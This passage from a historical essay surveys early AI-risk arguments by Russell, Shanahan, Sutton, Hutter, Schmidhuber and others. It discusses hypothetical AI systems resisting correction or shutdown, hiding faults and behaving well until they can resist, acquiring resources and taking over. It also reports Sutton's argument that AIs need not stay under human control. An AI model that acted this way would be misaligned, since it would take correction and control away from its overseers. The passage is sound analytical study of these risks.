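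In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues addressed another weakness, that people going about their business are often poor teachers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a two-player game. The human knows the true reward function, described by a parameter $\theta$. The robot does not, but it receives the same reward as the human, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn and to ask.

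They illustrated this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If $\theta=0.52$, she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely now knows only that $\theta$ is above a half, and its average estimate is 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Her best behaviour changes when a robot is watching, so a robot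 that assumes she is acting as if alone will sometimes misread her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current beliefs about $\theta$, not the history behind those beliefs. This makes the problem much easier to solve than most games between two players with different information, though it can still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for larger games, including one about cooking in which the human sometimes waits a turn because picking an ingredient would confuse the robot. The paper describes the method as "still far from" handling value alignment in the real world.

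The game leaves out much of what Russell had found difficult in 2015. The human in it knows her preferences exactly, they never change, and she is the only person who matters. The robot must also start with a set of possible values for $\theta$ that includes the true one. If people care about something outside that set, the robot cannot learn it however long it watches them, and the original problem of the omitted variable returns.

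### What Russell left open

Russell's public statements in 2014 and 2015 described alarming possibilities but were cautious about timing. In his slides, he listed "It's right around the corner" as a misconception about superintelligence and wrote that few AI researchers thought it was imminent. In the November comment, he conceded that nothing he had written proved that AI would end the world, but he thought it was enough to have a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

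This makes him unlike Legg, whose case for concern included a probability distribution over when human-level AI would arrive. Russell could hold claims 4 and 5 with only a weak version of claim 2. Showing that human-level AI was 60 years away would have badly damaged Legg's forecast but barely weakened Russell's argument.

He also gave five reasons for optimism in the Edge essay:

1. People have left an enormous record of what they do and of what they think about what others do.
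2. Machines can share what they learn about the values that people have in common.
3. Companies have a financial reason to solve the problem, because customers will not want a household robot that misunderstands them.
4. Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
5. A machine that is very unsure what people want, and averse to risk, should talk to them at length before it does anything serious.

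The first reason has held up well, since the record of human attitudes has turned out to be extremely useful for machines that learn from text. The third is good for everyday failures but weaker for rare and enormous ones, since a product can satisfy its customers for years before anyone discovers what it would do with much more power. The fourth seems doubtful to me, because no event reveals what people really value in the way that the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right. The fifth depends on getting the level of caution right, because a machine that stopped for every possible objection would never act.

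Russell also had a near-term case for the same research. He wrote that self-driving cars and domestic robots would need to share a good deal of the human value system long before anyone built a superintelligence. Dr Lind, the hypothetical radiology researcher, could support Russell's whole research programme for this reason alone. The priorities document relies on the same overlap between near-term and long-term concerns.

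One of Russell's hedges was that researchers did not yet understand how far a small error in a machine's values becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at making decisions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error is enough to keep a system from its goal. The system can stay at a stepping stone or move on to the real goal, which gives a large reward $M$ but then leaves the system in an ordinary state for a very long time before it can earn more. If the designers mistakenly give a little credit for being at the stepping stone, the system can earn an average of $M/20$ by staying there, more than it would by going for the goal, so it never reaches the goal. This shows that small errors can be disastrous in some settings, but not how common such settings are. Researchers are still trying to formalise the connection between wrong objectives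 and disaster, recently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite reply to people who thought the danger was centuries away came from nuclear physics. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford made the "moonshine" remark that the priorities document cites. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist staying in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that the problem of releasing nuclear energy had gone from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours.

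That is an exaggeration. Szilard's idea on 12 September undermined a confident denial made less than a day earlier, but he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. He did his experiment with uranium in March 1939, five and a half years later, after other physicists had discovered fission. The first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nearly 12 years after Szilard's idea.

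The story is a reason for uncertainty about AI, but it doesn't establish a probability, and someone could counter with the example of fusion power, which has taken far longer than many physicists hoped. A sceptic could even take comfort from the longer interval, because if AI followed the same course, the field would have several years of warning between the decisive idea and the dangerous machine. Russell would say that several years may not be enough. Whether they are enough depends on how hard value alignment is, which can't be learned from nuclear history.

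### Whether people could correct the objective later

One objection to the argument from misspecified objectives is that engineers rarely get an objective right the first time and do not need to, because they can watch a system misbehave and fix it. On this view, nobody would make the mistake that the argument describes and give a machine a permanent objective and unlimited power at the same time. As machines became more capable, people would find the faults in their objectives and correct them while the damage was still small.

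The square-root example supports this objection. Suppose the division starts at the ideal 5 and 5, and the machine moves one unit a year from safety to output. After two years the division is 7 and 3, which is worth 4.38 instead of 4.47, so someone who notices then has lost almost nothing. The last step, from 9 and 1 to 10 and 0, accounts for 0.84 of the total loss of 1.31. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved something similar in their model, where a human who revises the objective at regular intervals can end up better off even though every version is incomplete.

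Russell's reply, which comes from the last step of his argument, is that a sufficiently capable machine will foresee the correction and prevent it, because a machine with a new objective would no longer pursue the old one. He wrote that switching it off would be no easier than beating the Go program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares". In the November comment he also warned that a highly capable decision-maker could have an irreversible effect on humanity, which a later correction could not undo. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not answer the point that a machine would resist correction, because their robot has no way to refuse a new objective.

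The objection therefore succeeds if the serious faults in a machine's objective show up while people can still change it, and Russell is right if some stay hidden until the machine can resist. A capable machine might have reason to behave well until then, which would make hidden faults more likely, but neither side had evidence from real systems in 2015. Russell also gave reasons for starting early that apply in either case. He pointed out in his slides that commercial and military momentum would only grow, and that professional standards and international rules take a long time to establish. He and Allan Dafoe defended the concern again in a 2016 reply to Oren Etzioni.

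Russell proposed building machines that have a reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 2. If it lets people stop it, and they do so only when the action is bad, the expected value is 6. So a machine that serves people's real preferences, but is uncertain what they are, does best to leave its off switch working.

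The incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 99% certainty, acting alone is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so losing more than 0.1 by waiting would make acting alone the better option. The incentive also disappears if people are bad at judging when to intervene. Still, this design is an improvement on a machine with a fixed objective, which gains nothing from being stopped.

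### From a research programme to a prohibition

Russell spent the following years trying to make this idea the basis of the field. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and argued in *Human Compatible* that researchers had to abandon AI's "standard model", in which a machine optimises a fixed objective. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposed instead building machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people.

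He also began to claim that the danger had already appeared in a mild form. In 2019 he wrote that social media companies had designed their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms had learned to change what users wanted so that users would click more. This is a good example of an objective that omits something people care about. But Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO, which have too many other causes to be evidence for his argument. He was still as cautious about timing as before, and thought it "quite unlikely" that superhuman AI would arrive in the next few years.

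Russell's view of regulation changed much more. In November 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". He later signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell's 2014 co-author Wilczek. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures in a newsletter.

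In a comment in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers thought might well cause human extinction. This description fits the statement's demand for scientific consensus but understates the rest of the text. The signers use the word "prohibition", and they also require public support, a political condition that a perfectly safe machine could fail to meet.

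The two positions can be reconciled, since a prohibition on building superintelligence could leave most basic research alone. But in 2014 Russell expected the field to change its own goals, and by 2025 he wanted someone to stop it from going further until it had. The scientific condition may also be very hard to meet. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* described a deeply divided field and said the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause had not slowed the industry.

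## Murray Shanahan and the study of scenarios without predictions

Murray Shanahan shared Russell's worry about machines that pursue badly chosen goals, but he spent more time on what kind of mind a human-level AI would have, a question that Russell's argument does not depend on. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), a short book for general readers, he described several ways such an AI might arise and what might happen next. He offered these as scenarios rather than forecasts. In his view, an outcome deserves study if it is possible and grave.

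### From logic to the brain

Shanahan received his doctorate in computer science from Cambridge in 1988 and worked in symbolic AI until about 2000, according to the Real Time Club's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice for one of his talks. A symbolic program reasons by applying logical rules to sentences about the world. In an undated interview with Y Combinator, he recalled that a chapter of his thesis was about the frame problem, the question of how a thinking machine can ignore what is irrelevant. For example, the walls stay the same colour when a robot moves a microphone, but a program that has to work out explicitly everything that stays the same will never get anything done.

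Shanahan gave up on symbolic AI because he did not think it was moving towards AGI, and turned to the brain as the one working example of general intelligence. At Imperial he simulated large networks of neurons. He said in *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) that the change had meant throwing away the reputation he had built. He had worked in a confident research programme that stalled, which may be one reason he was so wary of predicting dates.

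Shanahan was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, but any public recognition he had came from his connection to *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot called Ava who manipulates a visitor into helping her escape. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film, read Shanahan's earlier book on consciousness while working on the script. Shanahan told Y Combinator that the script was 95% finished when he saw it and that he wasn't sure he had ever officially been the film's scientific adviser, so the plot is not a guide to his opinions.

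The script for the ending included a direction to show the world through Ava's eyes as "utterly alien", but Garland dropped it. Shanahan objected to a shot in which Ava smiles to herself because he found it too human. He liked that viewers could not tell whether she was a machine that had gone horribly wrong or a person who had to fight her way out. He was just as unsure what a real human-level AI would be like.

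### Two ways to build one

*Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016) describes one route in the book, which is to copy a brain. Shanahan assumed that physical processes in the brain fully determine how people act on what they sense, so an artificial copy of all the neurons and their connections should behave like the original. A human brain has about 80 billion neurons, too many to copy in 2015, but a mouse brain has about 70 million, and Shanahan thought existing computers could simulate that many. Once researchers had mapped and copied a mouse brain, they could enlarge it roughly a thousandfold and add parts for abilities such as language. He admitted that this would take breakthroughs nobody could yet specify.

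Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, objected that researchers had essentially finished mapping the wiring of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about its simple brain. This is a good objection to treating a wiring map as a blueprint, since the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. It doesn't refute Shanahan's premise, which is about a complete copy, but it does suggest that making such a copy would take much longer. In *The Technological Singularity* (2020), a review with the same title as Shanahan's book, Wyatt reports that Shanahan expected AI at about the level of a mouse to become feasible in the near term. More than ten years after the book came out, nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain.

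The other route is to engineer an AI from scratch, for example with reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program. In a 2015 podcast by the investment firm a16z, Shanahan said that the program had learned which actions tended to bring rewards, but that it never imagined a course of action and its results before acting. He called this missing ability "inner rehearsal" and expected it to become a popular research topic.

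Shanahan had also changed his mind about whether intelligence needs a body. Ten years earlier he would have said that it had to develop in a body that moves among objects. By 2015 he thought a machine might learn the same things from the internet's many videos of people picking things up and putting them down. This suggestion has held up better than the idea about the mouse brain, because the most capable systems since then have learned mainly from records that people left.

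### Why the next step could be quick

Perkowitz quotes Shanahan's belief that human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence. Some of his reasons apply even if the machine discovers nothing about intelligence. It would not need to eat or sleep, it could run on faster hardware, and its owners could copy it. A machine working 168 hours a week does as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If it also thinks ten times as fast as a person and its owners make a hundred copies, they have the equivalent of 4,200 employees, none of them cleverer than the original. If the owners set them to work on AI, the next version should arrive sooner. Shanahan also described the more familiar intelligence explosion.

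The calculation assumes plentiful computing power. If the first emulated brain needed the world's largest computer and ran at a tenth of human speed, nobody could run a hundred copies, and the step beyond human level would have to wait for better hardware. Shanahan had a good case that the step could be quick, but "almost inevitably" seems too strong to me for an argument that depends on so many unknown engineering requirements.

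### Human-like or alien

In February 2015 Shanahan gave a lecture in Cambridge, *Minds Like Ours* (Shanahan, 2015), in which he linked the danger of AI to how it is built. An AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that people could not easily predict, and would therefore be hard to control, especially if it could modify its own design. An AI modelled on the human brain might be easier to understand and might even be capable of empathy. But it might then also be capable of suffering, and he asked whether anyone should want to create such an AI.

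Shanahan discussed suffering again in his Edge essay *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015). He thought human-level intelligence required awareness of the world, because people use language mainly to talk about the world. It did not obviously require the capacity to suffer, since he could easily imagine a machine that did every intellectual task "coldly and without feeling". But a human-level AI would presumably have goals, and someone could thwart it at every turn. He did not know whether that would count as suffering, and he suspected that people would find out only when they met such a machine, when it might be too late to decide against building it.

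Like most of the other researchers who endorsed concern about AI in 2015, Shanahan wrote about what machines might do to people, but he also worried about how people might treat machines. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, he described a brain-like AI whose reward function was tuned so that it wanted only to work, and remarked that many corporations would consider it the perfect employee.

A human-like AI would also not necessarily be safe. People are capable of empathy and still deceive and kill one another, and a human-like AI that its owners could copy and speed up would have far more power than any person has had. For an engineered AI, Shanahan considered building moral constraints into the reward function, so that breaking one would give an overwhelmingly negative score. He called this "surprisingly difficult to implement", and an example shows one reason. Suppose breaking a constraint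 loses a million points, and driving a patient to hospital earns 100 points but has a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone. The expected score is 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the machine leaves the patient at home. If the designers lower the penalty to 10,000, the trip scores 90, but the machine will now injure someone for certain whenever doing so gains it more than 10,000 points. The designers would also have to define harm, which is the problem Russell had found with objectives in general.

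### Possible, grave and undated

Shanahan told Imperial College London that human-level AI might arrive this century and that its consequences could be enormous. "Even if it's decades away, we need to start talking about them now," he said. He had started the book a couple of years earlier, when few people even in AI knew the basic arguments, so his interest does not seem to have come from Bostrom's book or Musk's warnings. According to Penguin Random House's website, he aimed to investigate a range of scenarios without making predictions. He thought discussions of AI could go wrong either by giving the impression that human-level AI was imminent or by supposing that it would never happen.

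There were good reasons not to name a year for human-level AI. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, in which quantitative trends tended to do better than expert opinion. The trends available for AI were mostly in hardware, but human-level AI also depends on new algorithms, and nobody can plot when those will arrive. Similarly, Shanahan told Y Combinator that the fastest supercomputers might match the brain's computing power by about 2022, but he thought "an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs" would remain.

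Shanahan did not always avoid predictions. When *Ex Machina* came out in January 2015, he told The Sunday Post that there was no real prospect of anything like Ava in the next ten years or so, but "quite a good chance" of human-level intelligence within 100 years. This forecast was so loose that it was compatible with both Legg's 2028 and 2110.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Dubhashi and Lappin objected that if a catastrophe deserves research because it is possible and would be serious, the same reasoning seems to justify research on any catastrophe that anyone can imagine. They wrote that much or all of the case for existential risk from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility", which countless other threats share. They argued that a threat deserves a response when people have a good estimate of the risk and understand what causes it, as with climate change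 and gene editing.

They were right that mere logical possibility is no reason to act. It is logically possible that whistling on a Tuesday will one day destroy the world, but it is equally possible that only whistling on Tuesdays keeps the world going, so nobody has a reason to start or stop.

When Shanahan called human-level AI "possible", he meant more than that it was conceivable. Brains exist, so general intelligence can arise from matter. He knew of no law of nature against building it another way, and rich companies were paying clever people to try. In an interview with Nancy Mendoza about a new research centre, he said it would be reckless not to consider human-level AI "as a possible outcome of today's research".

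Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of superintelligence to be "exceedingly small", at least in the foreseeable future, but they also wrote that AI was too immature for any credible assessment of the risk. These claims conflict, because nobody can know that the risk is exceedingly small without being able to assess it.

Rough arithmetic shows that Shanahan could justify a small research programme without a forecast, but not a very large one. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 7 billion people then alive, each life is worth $1 million, and the research would remove one thousandth of the danger. A $10 million programme then pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above about one in 700,000. Someone who finds Shanahan's scenarios at all credible will probably accept that, whatever year they have in mind. A $10 billion programme needs a probability above about one in 700,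 so justifying it requires arguing about how likely the catastrophe is and when it might come.

The calculation also depends heavily on the one thousandth. Research on a danger with no known mechanism would remove none of it, because nobody would know what to study. Shanahan could at least name topics, such as the design of reward functions and ways to make a machine's decisions easier to inspect. His argument therefore supports a modest amount of research on dangers that people know how to investigate. It doesn't help anyone choose between that research and work on pandemics, or on job losses from automation, which Dubhashi and Lappin considered a much more real threat from AI.

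### The five claims

Shanahan clearly held claim 1, that research on making AI do what people want is worth doing now. He signed the open letter, and at the new centre he planned work on making machines' decisions transparent, so that a doctor could see why a program had recommended one treatment over another. He considered claim 2, human-level AI within decades, only a possibility. He was more confident about claim 3, that superintelligence could follow, than his general caution would suggest.

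Shanahan took seriously the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe without malice (claim 4). He explained it to Mendoza with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and eventually turns all of Earth's resources into them. Perkowitz's review reports that Shanahan thought the chances of AI turning monstrous were slim, though "slim" is Perkowitz's word. Shanahan only partly agreed that technical work on the danger should start early (claim 5). He asked for discussion and for preparation based on educated guesses, and much of what he wanted to study was philosophical, including what rights an AI might have and how people would live in a society without work.

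He repeated this position often. *Outreach*, the list of media appearances on Shanahan's website, has 39 entries for 2014 and 2015, including three BBC interviews on 2 December 2014, the day of Stephen Hawking's warning. Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* introduced him as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". In another college interview, *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, he told Smith he would like a film that showed AI in a positive light, with people and machines living in harmony. In October 2016 he opposed the motion "This House Fears the Rise of Artificial Intelligence" at the Cambridge Union. All of this is consistent with his book, since someone can think a danger deserves study without fearing it.

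### His weight as a witness, and the move to DeepMind

In 2015 Shanahan was a roboticist and cognitive scientist who had worked in AI for nearly 30 years, but he was not a machine-learning practitioner. Even in 2018, when he was working on neural networks, he said in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this was "not really where my background is". His endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what people who trained neural networks believed. His opinion on copying brains deserves more weight because he had built models of brains. He had a book and a film to promote but, unlike Legg and Hassabis, no company.

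Shanahan took the subject to machine-learning researchers in December 2015, when he co-organised a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us" at NIPS, the field's main conference. By then he had also run DeepMind's Atari program in his laboratory. He remembered watching the gunship in *Space Invaders* flicker about uselessly for hours before it improved. The program eventually got very good, but it had no notion of objects or rules, and this led him back to symbolic AI in search of ideas that could be combined with neural networks.

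In 2017 Shanahan took a joint post at DeepMind and Imperial. In 2018 he still said of creating human-level AI that "we're a long way from being able to do that". He was still at DeepMind in January 2025, as a principal research scientist, according to The Human Podcast's *Who is Google DeepMind Scientist / Ex Machina Advisor, Murray Shanahan?* (2025).

Later chatbots fitted neither of Shanahan's 2015 routes. Their designers did not copy a brain, yet they talk like people because they learned from what people wrote. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan and two co-authors suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, a chatbot that begs its users not to switch it off is acting as a frightened character would, and need not feel any fear. They warned against taking much comfort from this, because a person tricked by a chatbot into sending money has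 lost the money even if the chatbot was only playing a part. This is a version of claim 4 that requires neither superintelligence nor a machine that wants anything, but it gives little indication of how likely he now thinks a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is.

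## Researchers who expected superhuman AI but judged it differently

Shanahan was also on a list of AI researchers that the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2015 in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. Alexander was answering journalists who wrote that real AI researchers did not worry about superintelligence and kept quoting the same few sceptics. He named ten living researchers, including Russell and Legg, and added Turing and Good. Six of the ten, Richard Sutton, David McAllester, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Marcus Hutter, Steve Omohundro and Andrew Davison, took superhuman machines as seriously as Legg did, but they disagreed about how dangerous such machines would be and even about whether people should try to control them.

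### What it took to get on the list

Alexander wanted people whom nobody could dismiss as outsiders. He required each to work on AI and machine learning, and to be either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company. Each also had to have spoken out strongly, more than once, about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

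The "and/or" in Alexander's criteria joins two different beliefs. A near-term singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by machines smarter than people, corresponds to claims 2 and 3 (human-level AI within decades, then superintelligence). Extreme risk is closer to claim 4 (catastrophe without malice). Alexander listed Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, alongside Russell because Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2040 and superhuman ones by 2050. But Moravec welcomed the prospect, since he thought of robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. In a later Slate Star Codex post about a survey of researchers, Alexander called the question of risk "very different" from questions about dates.

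The researchers are also less independent of one another than they look. Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber had all worked at the same Swiss institute, and Shanahan and Davison were both at Imperial College London, so half of the ten living researchers came from two institutions.

### Sutton and the enslavement problem

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one, and DeepMind's Atari program used this method. His opinion is therefore much better evidence than Shanahan's of what someone at the centre of machine learning could believe.

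The Puerto Rico conference was held under the Chatham House rule, but FLI put Sutton's slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, on its website. He gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving, and advised people to allow for it in their career plans. He thought the history of the field favoured general methods. In chess, Go, language and vision, researchers had expected human ideas to be the key, and each time large amounts of search or data had worked better. Even so, he underestimated progress in Go. He projected a computer world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. A month before that match, Sutton was still writing that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive within our lifetimes.

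Sutton ended the talk with what he called the hard problem, sharing power. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion. He thought slavery was morally wrong and did not work in the long run. "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work," he wrote, for an audience that included Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He said that if they succeeded in making superintelligent slaves, they would have superintelligent adversaries.

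Sutton wanted people to accept that AIs "will not all be under our control" and would compete and cooperate with humans, much as other people do. (Alexander's quotation leaves out "all", which makes the prediction much more extreme.) He thought society would need legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make this work out well, and that conventional humans would inevitably become less important. He told his audience to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

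This is nearly the opposite of the research programme in the priorities document, which called for machines that would accept shutdown. In Sutton's view, such work risks turning the machines into enemies. But by his own definition, a machine that wanted what its owner wanted would not be a slave, because nobody would need to coerce it. His argument is therefore strong against confining a machine whose goals conflict with ours, but weak against value alignment, provided that value alignment works.

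It's also unclear why sharing power would be safe. Laws restrain people partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else combined. Sutton expected the new beings to be "inevitably much more powerful" than people, and he gave no reason in the slides why they would follow rules people had made.

Sutton has since become more enthusiastic. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), from the Alberta institute he advises, describes his goal as understanding intelligence well enough to create greater intelligences or become them. He took a post at Keen Technologies, an AGI company, and appeared with Faggella on the podcast episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. At the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February 2026, he argued against "centralized control based on fear/safety", both of AI and of people, and for decentralised cooperation. He called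 AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wanted people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

He does not think today's chatbots are that step. After winning the 2024 Turing Award, he gave Dwarkesh Patel an interview titled *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Patel understood the main objection to be that large language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling would remove the need for a new design.

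### McAllester's servants

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, wanted the kind of obedient machine that Sutton objected to. He had served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and led its discussion of long-term control. Alexander collected several of his remarks. McAllester told a newspaper that machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". In a 2014 blog post he argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, and quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years. He thought this uncertainty made it prudent to think about friendly AI.

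Still, McAllester expected the early stages of AGI to be safe, because the systems would not be too intelligent. Researchers could use them to test ways of making later systems safe. This might solve the chicken-and-egg problem that Legg described in 2011, when he doubted that anyone could make an AGI safe before understanding how one would work.

The plan depends on how long the safe period lasts. Ten weeks might be too short for even one experiment, and McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction" in which machines repeatedly improve themselves, which could shorten the period. The results would also have to carry over from weak machines to strong ones. If Russell was right that some faults stay hidden until a machine can resist correction, the early experiments could be falsely reassuring.

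McAllester (2024) worked out the idea in more detail in *AI Safety*, a lecture for his deep-learning course. He proposed that the law allow AGI only as personal servants, each with the sole goal of fulfilling one person's requests within the law. The owner would be legally responsible for what the servant did and could read its thoughts. Everyone would have a servant, which would limit how much power any one person could gain. Such a servant would have no will of its own that could be coerced, so it would not be a slave in Sutton's sense.

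McAllester acknowledged that a servant would have reason to preserve itself and acquire money and power, but thought this appropriate because its owner would want the same things. That seems too quick, since someone who asks her servant to make her rich may want the money without wanting everything the servant would do to prevent interruptions. He also told his students that current models were safe because they had no persistent goals and only waited for the next instruction. This reassurance soon became outdated as developers built agents that pursue a task through many steps, though he had said that such systems were inevitable.

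### Schmidhuber's ecology of machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland had developed a neural network that Google and others used for speech recognition, thought someone might give one machine a good goal but could not do so for all of them. In March 2015 he answered questions on Reddit and said, in a reply that Alexander quotes, that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". He then described the Gödel machine, his theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change serves its original goal. Its builders therefore have a chance to choose a good goal at the start, but other people would build Gödel machines with other goals, and the machines would compete.

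He had been blunter in Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011). He said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", and that the survivors would decide in hindsight which values had been good. Asked for the probability that badly done AI would wipe out humanity, he answered "Low for the next few months." He rated the chance of an AI improving itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days as "High for the next few decades", mostly because he thought some of his own group's work was almost there.

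These answers don't fit together well, as one reader of the interview noticed. If a machine can become massively superhuman in two days, a rival that starts a week later has to compete with a superintelligence, so the likely result is one winner rather than an ecology. Schmidhuber could reply that a machine still needs factories and energy, which take longer to acquire. But then the first machine's rapid improvement matters less than he implied.

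FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes his reasons for optimism. He guessed that there was no lasting way to control systems much smarter than people, but he hoped there would not be too many goal conflicts. He expected clever machines to be interested mostly in one another, as goats are in goats. He added that people are much smarter than ants but kill only the few that invade their homes. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so he thought robots would have far more to gain in the asteroid belt. He thought the biggest threat to humans would still be other humans, because they want similar things.

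The comparison with ants is not very reassuring, because a builder who pours concrete over a nest harms the ants without any hostility toward them. This is the kind of harm claim 4 describes. The asteroid belt argument shows that the Earth would be a small part of what advanced robots could use, but not that they would leave it alone. They would also have to start on Earth, because the factories are here.

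### Hutter's two explosions

Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's thesis, is on Alexander's list for a paper that treats the end of human control as a topic for calm analysis. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. The case for the speed explosion starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, the next doubling takes two years. Machines running twice as fast then need one year for another doubling, then six months, and so on. The total time in years is

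$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4$$

after which speed would be infinite, although Hutter expected physical limits to stop the process earlier.

More speed need not mean more intelligence. If someone ran a simulated world twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Intelligence may also have an upper limit, because no agent can score higher than AIXI on the scale that Hutter and Legg devised. A score $I$ that approaches a maximum of 1 does not explode, though plotting $1/(1-I)$ instead can make it seem to. As $I$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, $1/(1-I)$ rises from 10 to 1,000. Hutter still thought machines much more intelligent than people were plausible, and doubted only whether the result should be called an intelligence explosion.

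Hutter contrasted an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, with an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. People outside the machines could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete for resources with superior intelligences and could probably only flee. Escape would soon become impossible, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". This scenario is more alarming than Schmidhuber's asteroid belt scenario, though it doesn't require the machines to be malicious.

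Hutter also argued that good initial goals might not last. People could choose the goals of the first systems, but "ultimately we will lose control", because AGIs would go on to build other AGIs. Those that wanted resources would acquire more of them and spread. If one machine in a hundred has this goal, and such machines double in number every month while the rest increase by half, the resource-seekers become the majority after 16 months. Hutter considered two exceptions, a world with a single mind and a tightly regulated society, though the latter might require a powerful world government and the loss of much freedom. His argument is a challenge to Sutton's preference for decentralised cooperation.

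Alexander quoted the paper's closing predictions, which include a fall in the value of an individual life but not the threat to people outside the machines, so the list understates how much danger Hutter described. Hutter chose not to address whether any of these futures was desirable, and did not recommend doing anything to prevent them.

### Omohundro and Davison

Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, argued for the danger most directly. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* was an early source of the argument, later used by Russell, that goal-driven systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. He thought that "all advanced AI systems" were likely to have such drives, and proposed a science of "utility engineering" to design goals with good consequences. He thought the matter might soon become critical. Omohundro was the only one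 of the six who clearly both explained how a catastrophe could happen and called for technical work on the problem.

Andrew Davison, who invented a system that lets a robot map its surroundings with a single camera, said the least about danger. He wrote on his web page *Singularity Indicators* that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp" and that scientists and the public should be talking about the subject. He also said he would try to state facts and not offer much opinion. Since 2006 he had taken seriously the idea that superhuman AI might arrive within perhaps 20 to 30 years, partly because of what he saw in his own field. By January 2012 he expected the page to stagnate, so the statement was at least three years old when Alexander used it. Davison worried that he was going out on a limb in "proper scientific circles", which makes his statement better evidence about the profession's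 attitude than about the risk.

The positions of all six on the five claims, up to 2015, were roughly these:

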